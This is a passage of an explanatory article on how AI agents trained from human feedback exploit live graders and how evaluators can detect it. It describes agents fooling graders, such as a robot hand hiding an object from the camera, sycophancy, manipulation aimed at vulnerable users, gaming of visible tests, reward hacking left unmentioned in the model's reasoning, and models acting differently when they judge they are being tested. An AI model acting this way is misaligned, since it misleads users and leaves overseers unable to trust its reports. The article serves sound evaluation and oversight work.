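# Detecting AI agents that exploit a live human grader instead of doing the task

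## How a person supplies reward and how an agent can exploit that

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward often comes from a formula or a game score, but in some systems it comes from a person who watches the program and signals approval or disapproval. This lets people teach tasks they cannot write a formula for, such as doing a graceful backflip or giving a helpful answer. However, the program may learn to earn approval without doing the task. This is hard to detect because the approval is often the only record of how well the task went.

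### Agents, policies and discounting

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, its policy shifts towards the actions that brought reward.

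The designer also chooses a *discount factor*, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one unit of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth about 0.90. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally. The agent is trained to maximize the *return*, which is the discounted total $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$.

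### Keys, comparisons and ratings

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person who gives feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. The feedback can be simple. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, recruited people online to teach a small simulated robot to find its way through a grid by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, which the software turned into +1 and −1. The trainers didn't know those numbers, only that pressing faster made the feedback stronger and that the robot could cope with small delays. To allow for reaction time, the software credited each press to what the robot had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. Robot laboratories still use this method. *Harnessing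 VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes an automatic success detector that can replace a "human-provided binary keyboard reward" when a real robot arm learns to close drawers and stack cubes.

A person can also say which of two attempts looked better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better one. People were much more consistent at comparing than at scoring. The method spread to language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, has almost become a synonym for learning from comparisons. Ratings are the remaining common form of feedback. *Reward Learning from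 Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a mapping from a piece of behaviour to a score, which may be binary or run from 1 to 10. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer collects binary ratings.

A *live grader* is a person who supplies reward, ratings or approval while the agent is acting or talking with them. Knox and Stone's trainers fit this definition. The contractors who compared clips are a borderline case, because they judged clips during training but never interacted with the agent directly.

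People are slow, and reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. Most systems therefore use a *reward model*, a program trained on human judgements to predict the reward a person would give. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run side by side. The policy acts and shifts towards higher predicted reward, the person compares clips of the resulting behaviour, and the reward model adjusts to fit the comparisons. The link between predicted rewards and human choices is

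$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the AI company's own account of the project, about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time were enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip, while the policy accumulated some 70 hours of experience.

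An agent may still receive reward from a reward model when nobody is watching. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, which fits a reward model to real-time human scores and continues training with it once the person is no longer available. The model can also have faults that no person shares. When Christiano and colleagues fitted theirs only to comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallied endlessly. The agent was exploiting a fault in the model, since nobody had judged such a rally and approved of it.

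A textbook reward depends only on the situation and the action, but a person's reward also depends on the policy they have been watching. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this difference as the central theoretical insight of research on human reward. A trainer who praises a clumsy first attempt may ignore the same move an hour later from an agent that usually does better.

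### What the agent maximises and what the person wants

Knox and Stone distinguish the *learning objective*, which is what the agent maximises (for instance, the expected sum of future human reward), from the *task objective*, which is what the person wants done. In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her and rewards every action that fits that goal. The robot has access only to the reward, not to the task objective, and it may collect more reward by dawdling on the way than by arriving.

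Knox and Stone took 19 reward models, each fitted to one trainer's feedback on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and trained new agents on them at a range of discount factors. With every model, agents trained at $\gamma = 1$ had the worst possible task performance but earned more predicted human reward per attempt than agents trained at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the original trainers had been teaching a $\gamma = 0$ agent and had no chance to respond to what the later agents did.

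A high score on the learning objective is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent did the task. It is evidence only if the grader is more likely to approve finished tasks than unfinished ones when judging *the behaviour this agent produces*. Training can undermine this condition because it reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, including any that the grader mistakenly rates too highly.

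In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reward developers want to maximise (such as correctness), the ratings people give, and the reward model's output, which is used in training. An agent can exploit differences between the reward model's output and people's ratings, or between those ratings and what developers want. Wen and colleagues consider exploiting the person harder and more harmful, since people can still recognise and reject bad output that scores well only with a reward model.

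### The simulated robot hand

The classic case of an agent fooling a human grader comes from the same 2017 project that produced the backflip. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. As with the backflip, a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The clips showed the scene from a single camera on a flat screen, which made depth hard to judge. OpenAI reported that the agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object while holding nothing.

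Each step of the process worked as designed. Evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, the reward model learned to predict high reward for such clips, and the policy moved towards producing them. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the story, note that the agent never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle an object. Hiding the object from view takes much less control, so the agent was presumably more likely to discover it by trial and error.

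OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. This helped them judge this task, but the agent still had the same incentive to fool them. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the trick occurred or how many evaluators fell for it, and the technical paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention it. This anecdote shows that an agent can learn to fool human evaluators, but not how common the problem is.

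### What counts as grader exploitation

*Grader exploitation* is earning a grader's reward in some way other than doing the intended task. It is a form of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective through its omissions or artifacts without improving the intended outcome.

Incompetence is easy to mistake for exploitation of the grader. A robot that drops a mug has failed at its task, but it has not exploited anyone. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a language model for office work, likewise excludes ordinary errors and incomplete work from reward hacking unless they serve to influence the evaluation. Failures that a grader happens to approve are harder to classify. A single one is weak evidence of exploitation. The evidence is much stronger if the policy shifts during training towards the kinds of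 failure that graders approve, so that approval rises but success does not.

Sometimes the agent succeeds and the grader fails to notice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs a software package with default settings, which print a message only if something goes wrong. A person who sees no message in the log cannot tell a successful installation from a skipped one. If the person suspects it was skipped, they may withhold approval from an agent that did the task, and the agent gains nothing from this mistake.

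Graders also make random mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which in a choice between two clips means a wrong answer about 5% of the time. If a grader approves 95% of successes and 5% of failures, however the agent succeeds or fails, an agent that succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts has an expected approval rate of $0.05 + 0.90s$. The agent can raise that rate only by raising $s$, so it cannot exploit this kind of noise. With the robot hand, however, the chance that a person would approve a failed grasp depended on where the hand was. Extra graders help against random mistakes, but they would not have helped much there, since all of them would have looked through the same camera. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)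 notes more generally that mistakes can be correlated across annotators.

An agent can exploit reward without intending to. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of progressing, with no information that anyone objected. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, likewise grant that a model can consistently take high-reward actions without reasoning about reward. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent their grader and act on beliefs about it. Whether an agent does this matters for predicting its behaviour in new settings, but not for deciding whether it earned approval by doing the task.

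### Three patterns

An agent may fool the grader about the result, as the robot hand did. In a software example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installing graphics tools can add a command that suppresses error messages. The grader sees only the log, so training favours hiding the errors if the grader thinks concealment is unlikely enough. Let $G$ be the true return of an attempt and $G_{obs}$ the return that the grader expects after seeing the log. The overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{obs} - G)$. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it raises both the average overestimation error and the average $G_{obs}$ compared with a reference policy, such as the one with the highest average $G$. The definition refers to the grader's beliefs but not to the agent's intentions. Language models can show the same pattern. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made their models better at persuading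 time-limited raters but barely more correct.

Another agent does the task properly, but only while reward is on offer. It deceives nobody about any particular attempt. This counts as exploitation only if the intended task includes carrying on afterwards, which it nearly always does, since people usually want a robot to keep tidying up when nobody is supervising it. Such an agent is hard to detect because, according to Højmark and colleagues, a model that pursues the grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Without the grader, the reward-seeking model has no reason to pursue that goal.

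Their experiment gives some idea of how strong the dependence can be. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from intermediate stages of a training run without safety training, and trained them on invented documents about what the model's grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is indirect evidence about an agent whose human grader has left, because the graders were automated and the experiment changed what the model believed about them without removing them.

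Finally, an agent that can do the task may seek approval instead. Many of Knox and Stone's agents, for example, did well early in training and then settled for behaviour that brought more reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes another well-known case, in which an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings were probably not the only cause.

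An agent can court approval without any falsehood. Lang and colleagues call it "overjustification" when a policy corrects the grader's underestimates at the expense of the work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting recounting last week's progress and leaves no time to plan the next step. They also prove a result for cases where what the grader sees is fully determined by what happens. In those cases, a policy that looks optimal to the grader but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that looks suboptimal to the grader.

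An agent can also treat some graders differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would show very little manipulation.

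## Choosing what to measure and when

Anyone testing for grader exploitation has to decide what to count and whether to count it while the grader is giving reward or after they have left. The easiest thing to count is the *approval rate*, the share of attempts that the live grader approves. The alternative is a *task measure*, which checks whether the agent did the intended task. It does not use the live grader's verdict and is not used in training. For a robot that loads a dishwasher, the task measure could be the number of dirty dishes left in the kitchen.

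### Four agents with the same approval rate

This example and its figures are invented. Four robots have learned to clear a kitchen of dirty dishes in ten minutes. Each learned from an owner who watches and presses a button to approve.

- The competent robot clears the kitchen.
- The robot that fools its owner slides some of the dishes behind the bread bin, and has learned to do so whether or not anyone is there.
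- The robot that works only for reward clears the kitchen when somebody is holding the button and often stops halfway when nobody is.
- The robot that courts its owner keeps breaking off to hold up a clean plate and often runs out of time. The owner finds this charming and approves anyway. Alone, the robot gets on with the dishes.

| Robot | Approval rate | Task success, owner present | Task success, owner absent |
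|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Fools its owner | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Works only for reward | 90% | 93% | 55% |
| Courts its owner | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The approval rate alone does not show how many approved attempts failed. If an owner approves 90 of 100 attempts and only 60 succeed, at least 30 of the approved attempts failed, but nobody can work that out without knowing how many succeeded.

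Suppose the evaluator counts dishes while the owner is watching. The robots that fool and court their owners now stand out because they score 60%, but the count does not distinguish them from each other. The robot that works only for reward scores 93%, the same as the competent one, because it does clear the kitchen whenever it can win approval.

Counting dishes only after the owner has left exposes that robot, but the one that courts its owner now scores 90%. That is within three points of the competent robot, a difference that chance alone would often produce with 100 attempts each. The evaluator also cannot tell the robot that fools its owner (60%) from the one that works only for reward (55%). The two need different remedies. A second camera would help an owner who can't see behind the bread bin, but would do nothing about a robot that stops when the owner goes out.

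Both counts are needed to tell the four robots apart. Success is high both times for the competent robot, low both times for the one that fools its owner, high then low for the one that works only for reward, and low then high for the one that courts its owner.

This works neatly because the example includes no other kinds of robot. A clumsy but honest robot with a very lenient owner could also have a 90% approval rate and 60% success in both conditions. Another robot might do worse alone because the owner's button presses had been guiding it through the job. The two counts narrow down the explanations, but the evaluator may need further tests to choose between those that remain.

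Programming agents show a similar pattern when automatic tests replace the human grader. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked but never saw a second set. They passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The visible score was about as informative as the 90% approval rate in the example. However, the experiment never had agents work without visible tests, so it corresponds only to the count made while the owner is present.

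### Three meanings of "afterwards"

Checking an agent "afterwards" can mean any of three things. In *re-grading*, someone who took no part in the interaction judges its record. In an *outcome check*, the evaluator waits for facts that nobody knew at the time, such as whether a repair held. In a *withdrawal test*, the evaluator runs the agent again with no grader and no reward, and scores it by the task measure.

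Re-grading and outcome checks happen late, but they score attempts the agent made while the grader was present, so their results would go in the "owner present" column of the table above. Only a withdrawal test can fill in the "owner absent" column.

| Procedure | Agent that fools the grader | Agent that works only for reward | Agent that courts the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | Caught if the record shows what the grader missed | Missed | Caught |
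| Outcome check | Caught once the truth comes out | Missed | Caught |
| Withdrawal test | Caught | Caught | Missed |

#### Re-grading the record

Re-grading works best against personal influence, because an outsider who reads the transcript has not been flattered and has no rapport with the agent. In Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users, another language model acted as the outside judge. It identified harmful conversations when the trained models openly encouraged users' drug use or agreed with extreme political views. It was less successful when the models nudged users towards a bad decision or misled them about a booking.

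The outsider will also be fooled by a deception that the record preserves, such as the robot hand's apparent grasp. Rereading the log won't reveal the error message that the assistant suppressed in the software example from Lang and colleagues. Re-graders therefore need more than the live grader had, such as a second camera angle or a chance to run the installed program. In the booking example, the user could not see that the booking tool had returned an error, but a re-grader who gets the tool's output as well as the conversation can catch the lie at once.

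Outsiders are also poor judges of some things. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) warns that people may find it harder to rate a conversation they were not part of, and Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared outsiders' ratings with participants' in *Online vs Offline*. They took 1,920 conversations between people and four chatbots, which the participants had rated for qualities such as empathy and politeness, and collected three outside ratings for each task. The outsiders' agreement with one another ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32 with the participants' ratings. The participants' ratings showed clear differences between the chatbots, but the outsiders' ratings separated only one from the rest.

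If a user found an assistant kind and a re-grader did not, that is little evidence that the assistant manipulated the user, because the re-grader may have missed something. This problem should be smaller for a factual question, such as whether the assistant booked the ticket.

The instructions to re-graders matter for the same reason. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outsiders read each dialogue with a description of its setting and answered the same questions as the user had. They were told to judge as if they were the user, which is sensible for predicting what users like. A re-grader checking for exploitation should instead say whether the agent did the task, since one who successfully imagines being the user may make the user's mistakes. An automatic judge that reproduces users' ratings will also reproduce their errors, so close agreement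 with users is not enough to make it a good check. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the human outsiders' ratings.

#### Checking outcomes

An outcome check can catch deceptions that no record would reveal. A traveller with a false confirmation finds out at the airport at the latest, and Williams and Carroll expect users to discover such lies eventually. Companies can also ask users for a second rating once the users know the outcome.

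The evaluator has to choose carefully which outcome to measure. Williams and Carroll filtered the training data to remove conversations that an outside judge considered harmful. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, with remarks about the weather at their destination. This assistant would get a perfect score on a check of whether the bookings it confirmed exist. The evaluator would have to measure how many of the users who wanted a ticket got one.

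An outcome check also misses an agent that works only for reward, because the attempts it made for the grader did succeed. It can catch such an agent only if the outcome depends on what the agent did later. For example, an owner who comes home after a week away and finds the sink full of dishes has in effect run a crude withdrawal test, because the sink shows what the agent did while no one was grading it.

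#### Running the agent again

Of the three procedures, only a withdrawal test exposes an agent that works only for reward. The 55% in the constructed example is one of many possible results, since such an agent might carry on out of habit or do nothing.

Since no human grades the new run, the evaluator needs another way to measure how well the agent did the task. The new run also needs to include the situations in which the agent learned to exploit people. Williams and Carroll tested their manipulative models on public benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, and the scores often barely differed from those before training. There was no difference when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting had been vulnerable. The benchmarks presumably contained few of the cues that had triggered the manipulation.

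### What a task measure needs

**The measure must be hidden from the agent and the grader.** An agent that can see the measure can work towards it directly. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, one agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

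Hiding the items may not be enough if the agent can tell it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a staged conflict between a user and a grader, concluded it was a test, and sided with the user because they expected the testers to want that.

The grader should not see the measure either. An owner who sees the dish count before pressing the button will approve according to the count, and the evaluator will not learn how the owner judges without it. The count would also reach the agent through the reward.

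**The measure must stay out of training.** *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run at Google that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who measured hacking by searching the reasoning for those words would have thought that it had fallen by more than half.

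Training on something close to the measure can have the same effect. Williams and Carroll mixed standard safety examples into the training of their manipulative models. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' benchmark scores.

**The measure must cover the whole task and nothing else.** Zhao and colleagues tested a database program with visible tests that checked each command separately and hidden tests that combined several commands in one query, as a real user would. The written specification already required every such combination. The researchers also checked that a reference program could pass both sets of tests, so impossible demands could not explain a low score on the hidden tests.

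Covering the whole task is hard. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) held back up to ten tests for each of 154 programming problems and compared the results with human review. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were clear cases of reward hacking, three relied on shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem.

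Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which seems too strong. In their experiments, weaker models had larger gaps, as one would also expect if poor engineering caused part of the gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) more cautiously holds that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor looks for specific signs, such as answers copied from the visible tests. Likewise, a gap between a live grader's approval and task success does not by itself prove exploitation.

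*Countdown-Code* also counts cheating only among programs that passed the visible tests, since otherwise a model that failed everything would appear perfectly honest. The equivalent for a live grader is the share of *approved* attempts that failed the task, which is at least a third for the robot that fools its owner. This measure leaves out attempts to cheat that did not work. Gabor and colleagues found programs that had some answers written into them and still failed the visible tests, and they warn that looking only at successful programs will not find every case. An evaluator should therefore count cheating among approved attempts to learn how far to trust approval, and among all attempts to learn how often the agent tries to cheat.

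A measure can also test for the wrong thing. When OpenAI trained agents to play Atari games from human feedback, it withheld the game score from them, so the score could serve as an independent check. The score was a good measure of the task for most of the games. But in the racing game Enduro, the researchers also trained agents to keep level with other cars, although the score rewards overtaking them. An agent that did exactly what its trainers wanted would have looked like a failure if judged by its score.

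### When no task measure exists

When a task has no easy independent check, evaluators usually have experts examine a random sample of attempts with more time and information than the live grader had. The experts might open the cupboards, run the software or call the airline.

The sample doesn't have to be large to expose a big discrepancy. If experts check 100 randomly chosen attempts and find that 60 succeeded, the true success rate is probably between 50% and 70%. This range is enough to show that a 90% approval rate is misleading, but not to distinguish 60% from 55%. To tell all four robots apart, the evaluator would need two such samples, one from attempts with the grader present and one from attempts without the grader.

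The sample has to be random because the attempts that attract attention are not typical. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that the system requests. A user who presses an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down button probably has a strong opinion, so the share of thumbs-up among volunteered ratings does not measure approval across all attempts. Checking only the attempts that users complained about would be worse, because users who have been fooled do not complain.

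Random sampling finds few cases of rare, targeted exploitation. If an agent manipulates only 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations will include two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none. The evaluator can sample more heavily from groups that seem vulnerable and then weight the results to match the whole population. Williams and Carroll recommend closely inspecting flagged conversations from the training distribution. This is a good way to find cases, but it cannot show how common they are. Gabor and colleagues reviewed what their detectors had flagged and spot-checked some of the rest, but they still describe their count of reward hacking as a lower bound.

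An AI judge can check far more attempts than experts can, once they have measured how often it is wrong. When Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge attempts at contest problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and, as far as they know, missed nothing. They caution that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large software projects. They also cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5 missed about 17% of the reward hacking in more complex tasks.

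The evaluator can also build a known opportunity to cheat into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a weakness in each of 89 programming environments so that software can detect when an agent exploits it. With a live grader, the evaluator could leave one cupboard outside the camera's view and put a scale in it. The scale would show whether anything was hidden in that cupboard, but it wouldn't detect the use of hiding places the evaluator hadn't thought of.

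Researchers can also replace the person with a simulated one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had simulated users label imagined behaviour before the agent acted, including behaviour chosen because the reward model rated it highly, perhaps wrongly. They then scored the agent in new starting situations by the true reward, which they knew because they had specified it. In a navigation task, their agent never entered an unsafe area, while agents trained by the methods they compared it with failed 75% of the time. But a simulated user has only the weaknesses that its designers gave it or that its underlying model happens to have, and an agent may find different ones in a real person.

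## Measuring task performance while the person gives reward

To test an agent while the person is still giving reward, an evaluator records the reward and the agent's task performance. Both should rise if the agent is learning the task. If reward rises while task performance stalls or falls, the agent has probably found something else that the person rewards.

### Keeping the log

For each step, the evaluator records the time, the agent's situation, its action and any reward from the person. For each attempt, the evaluator records whether the agent finished, how many steps it took and how much reward it collected. Agents often act at random during training to explore, so their ordinary attempts are a noisy measure of what they have learned. Evaluators can get a less noisy measure by saving a copy of the policy every few minutes and testing it separately. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) did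 this in *GUIDE*, where 50 people trained agents to find treasure or catch an opponent in a maze. Every two minutes, the researchers ran the latest copy through 100 attempts under conditions it had not encountered in training.

Total reward is hard to interpret because people change how they give reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Total reward can therefore rise even when the agent's behaviour has not improved. People's standards can also shift, and *Pref-GUIDE* shows nearly identical behaviour receiving very different scores at different times. The evaluator should record how often the person gave feedback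 and what share of it was positive, as well as total reward.

Comparing reward per step with reward per attempt also helps. An agent that wanders for 300 steps with occasional praise can collect more reward than one that finishes in 19 steps with constant praise. If reward per attempt is rising mainly because attempts are getting longer, the evaluator should look for loops, where the agent keeps returning to the same situation, and add up the reward it collects each time it returns.

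### Why a loop can be worth more than the goal

A *positive circuit* is a sequence of behaviour that ends where it began and earns more reward than punishment, so an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating it. In the earlier example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every step in her direction and ignores all others. If each reward is +1, the robot can alternate between stepping back for 0 and stepping forward for +1, averaging 0.5 per step indefinitely.

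Knox and Stone calculate what such a loop is worth. With an average reward of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the return is

$$0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.99^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

If the robot is one step away from the trainer and arriving ends the attempt, it receives the reward for that last step and then nothing more. Arriving is the better choice only if that step brings a reward of about 50. At one unit of reward per key press, the trainer would have to press the key about 50 times.

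The required reward falls quickly as the agent discounts future rewards more heavily. In this example it is about 4.7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.4 at 0.7. At a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the next rewards, +1 for arriving and nothing for stepping back, so it arrives. At a discount factor of 1, the loop's return is infinite, so no finite reward for arriving can match it.

The trainer in this example saw correctly that each step she rewarded brought the robot closer, so a better camera would not help her. The loop arises because the robot adds up her rewards, while she probably meant them as comments on individual steps. She could remove the loop by punishing each step away at least as heavily as she rewards each step towards her, or by rewarding only arrival.

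### Trainers mostly give praise

People who teach machines seldom punish enough to do this reliably. In the cake-baking experiment, an average of 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most people (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that the praise simply reflected the robot's improvement. Several participants thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing the robot because it showed no immediate reaction.

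Knox and Stone found an even more consistent pattern in data from their earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught agents to play Tetris and 19 taught the simulated car to get up its hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative over the whole session, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

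A more recent pilot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), also suggests this. It showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them successes and half failures. On average, people gave 1.7 times as much positive as negative feedback when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 times as much when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061). The surplus of positive feedback is harder to dismiss, but some of it may have been deserved, since people could give feedback at any point in a recording and a failed attempt may have included some good moves.

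A trainer can be generous overall without creating a positive circuit, by punishing the particular steps that would close a loop. Researchers have to examine the rewards themselves to find out whether trainers do this.

### Nineteen reward models and a hill

The clearest case of reward and task performance diverging is Knox and Stone's simulated car experiment, where agents with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted reward than agents with a discount factor of 0 but had the worst possible task performance. They tried 15 discount factors with each of the 19 reward models. Each agent made 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 time steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill. They scored the last 500 attempts.

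The worst possible score means that the car ran out of time on all of those attempts. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models still led to that score. At the discount factors in between, higher reward also went with worse driving. For 16 of the models, every discount factor that led to the worst possible score also produced more reward than any that led to a better score. The other three models broke this pattern by 15% or less.

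When Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, each car went round roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The agents had driven well earlier in training. Both observations count against a simpler explanation for the low scores, such as the agents never having learned to drive. An evaluator who had stopped testing while they were driving well would have passed all of them.

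However, these rewards were predictions, and nobody was watching when the cars began to circle. A live trainer might have noticed and started punishing them. The experiment therefore shows that maximising these people's past reward ruins performance, but not that they would have kept rewarding the circling.

### Live trainers in a grid

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained the agent at the same discount factor it would use. The agent was a robot in a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route from start to goal took 19 moves. Online workers had to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible" by pressing reward and punishment keys. A reward model learned from each press, and the agent replanned about 40 times per move, so it responded to new feedback within a few moves. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

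After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, spread across discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), but not significantly more often than agents at 0.7.

Knox and Stone found that, at each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that did. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and an evaluator who ranked the agents by approval would have put the failures at the top.

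Some trainers did adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, which had not been seen in earlier studies. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." This partly answers the objection to the analysis of the car, because people who can see that an agent is misbehaving do change their feedback, though often not enough to get it to the goal.

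Knox and Stone then searched the finished reward models for positive circuits. A computer can do this exhaustively in a small grid where each move has a predictable result, by reversing the sign of every reward and using the standard method for finding loops with a negative total in a network. They found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half had created one.

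For 35 of the reward models, circling would have been the best policy for an agent with a discount factor of 1. Many of the actual agents had lower discount factors and reached the goal without trouble. But a more far-sighted agent could later exploit a positive circuit in a reward model, so it is worth searching for these circuits even when measured task performance is good.

The published figures for this result differ. The preview in the same article gives 86.6%. Knox and Stone's earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also reports 35 of 42. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives 66.7%, which may be a mix-up because it is the share of trainers whose reward was mostly positive. The count of 35 is the most credible, since the detailed results also list where the seven models without a circuit came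 from.

### Removing the penalty for finishing

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal in these experiments because reaching it ends the attempt and stops the praise. Knox and Stone tried removing that penalty, without changing the trainers' job, by using a *continuing* version of the grid task. An agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start, and its later rewards counted towards the value of reaching the goal.

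The earlier example shows why this can work. If a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal, the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step by shuttling back and forth, but 1 per step by walking the route repeatedly. At a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling is still worth 50, but the route is now worth 100.

There is also a more general reason. Suppose a trainer is generous and adds a constant $c$ to every reward. In a continuing task this adds the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, to the return of every policy, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. In an *episodic* task, where the attempt ends after $n$ steps, it adds

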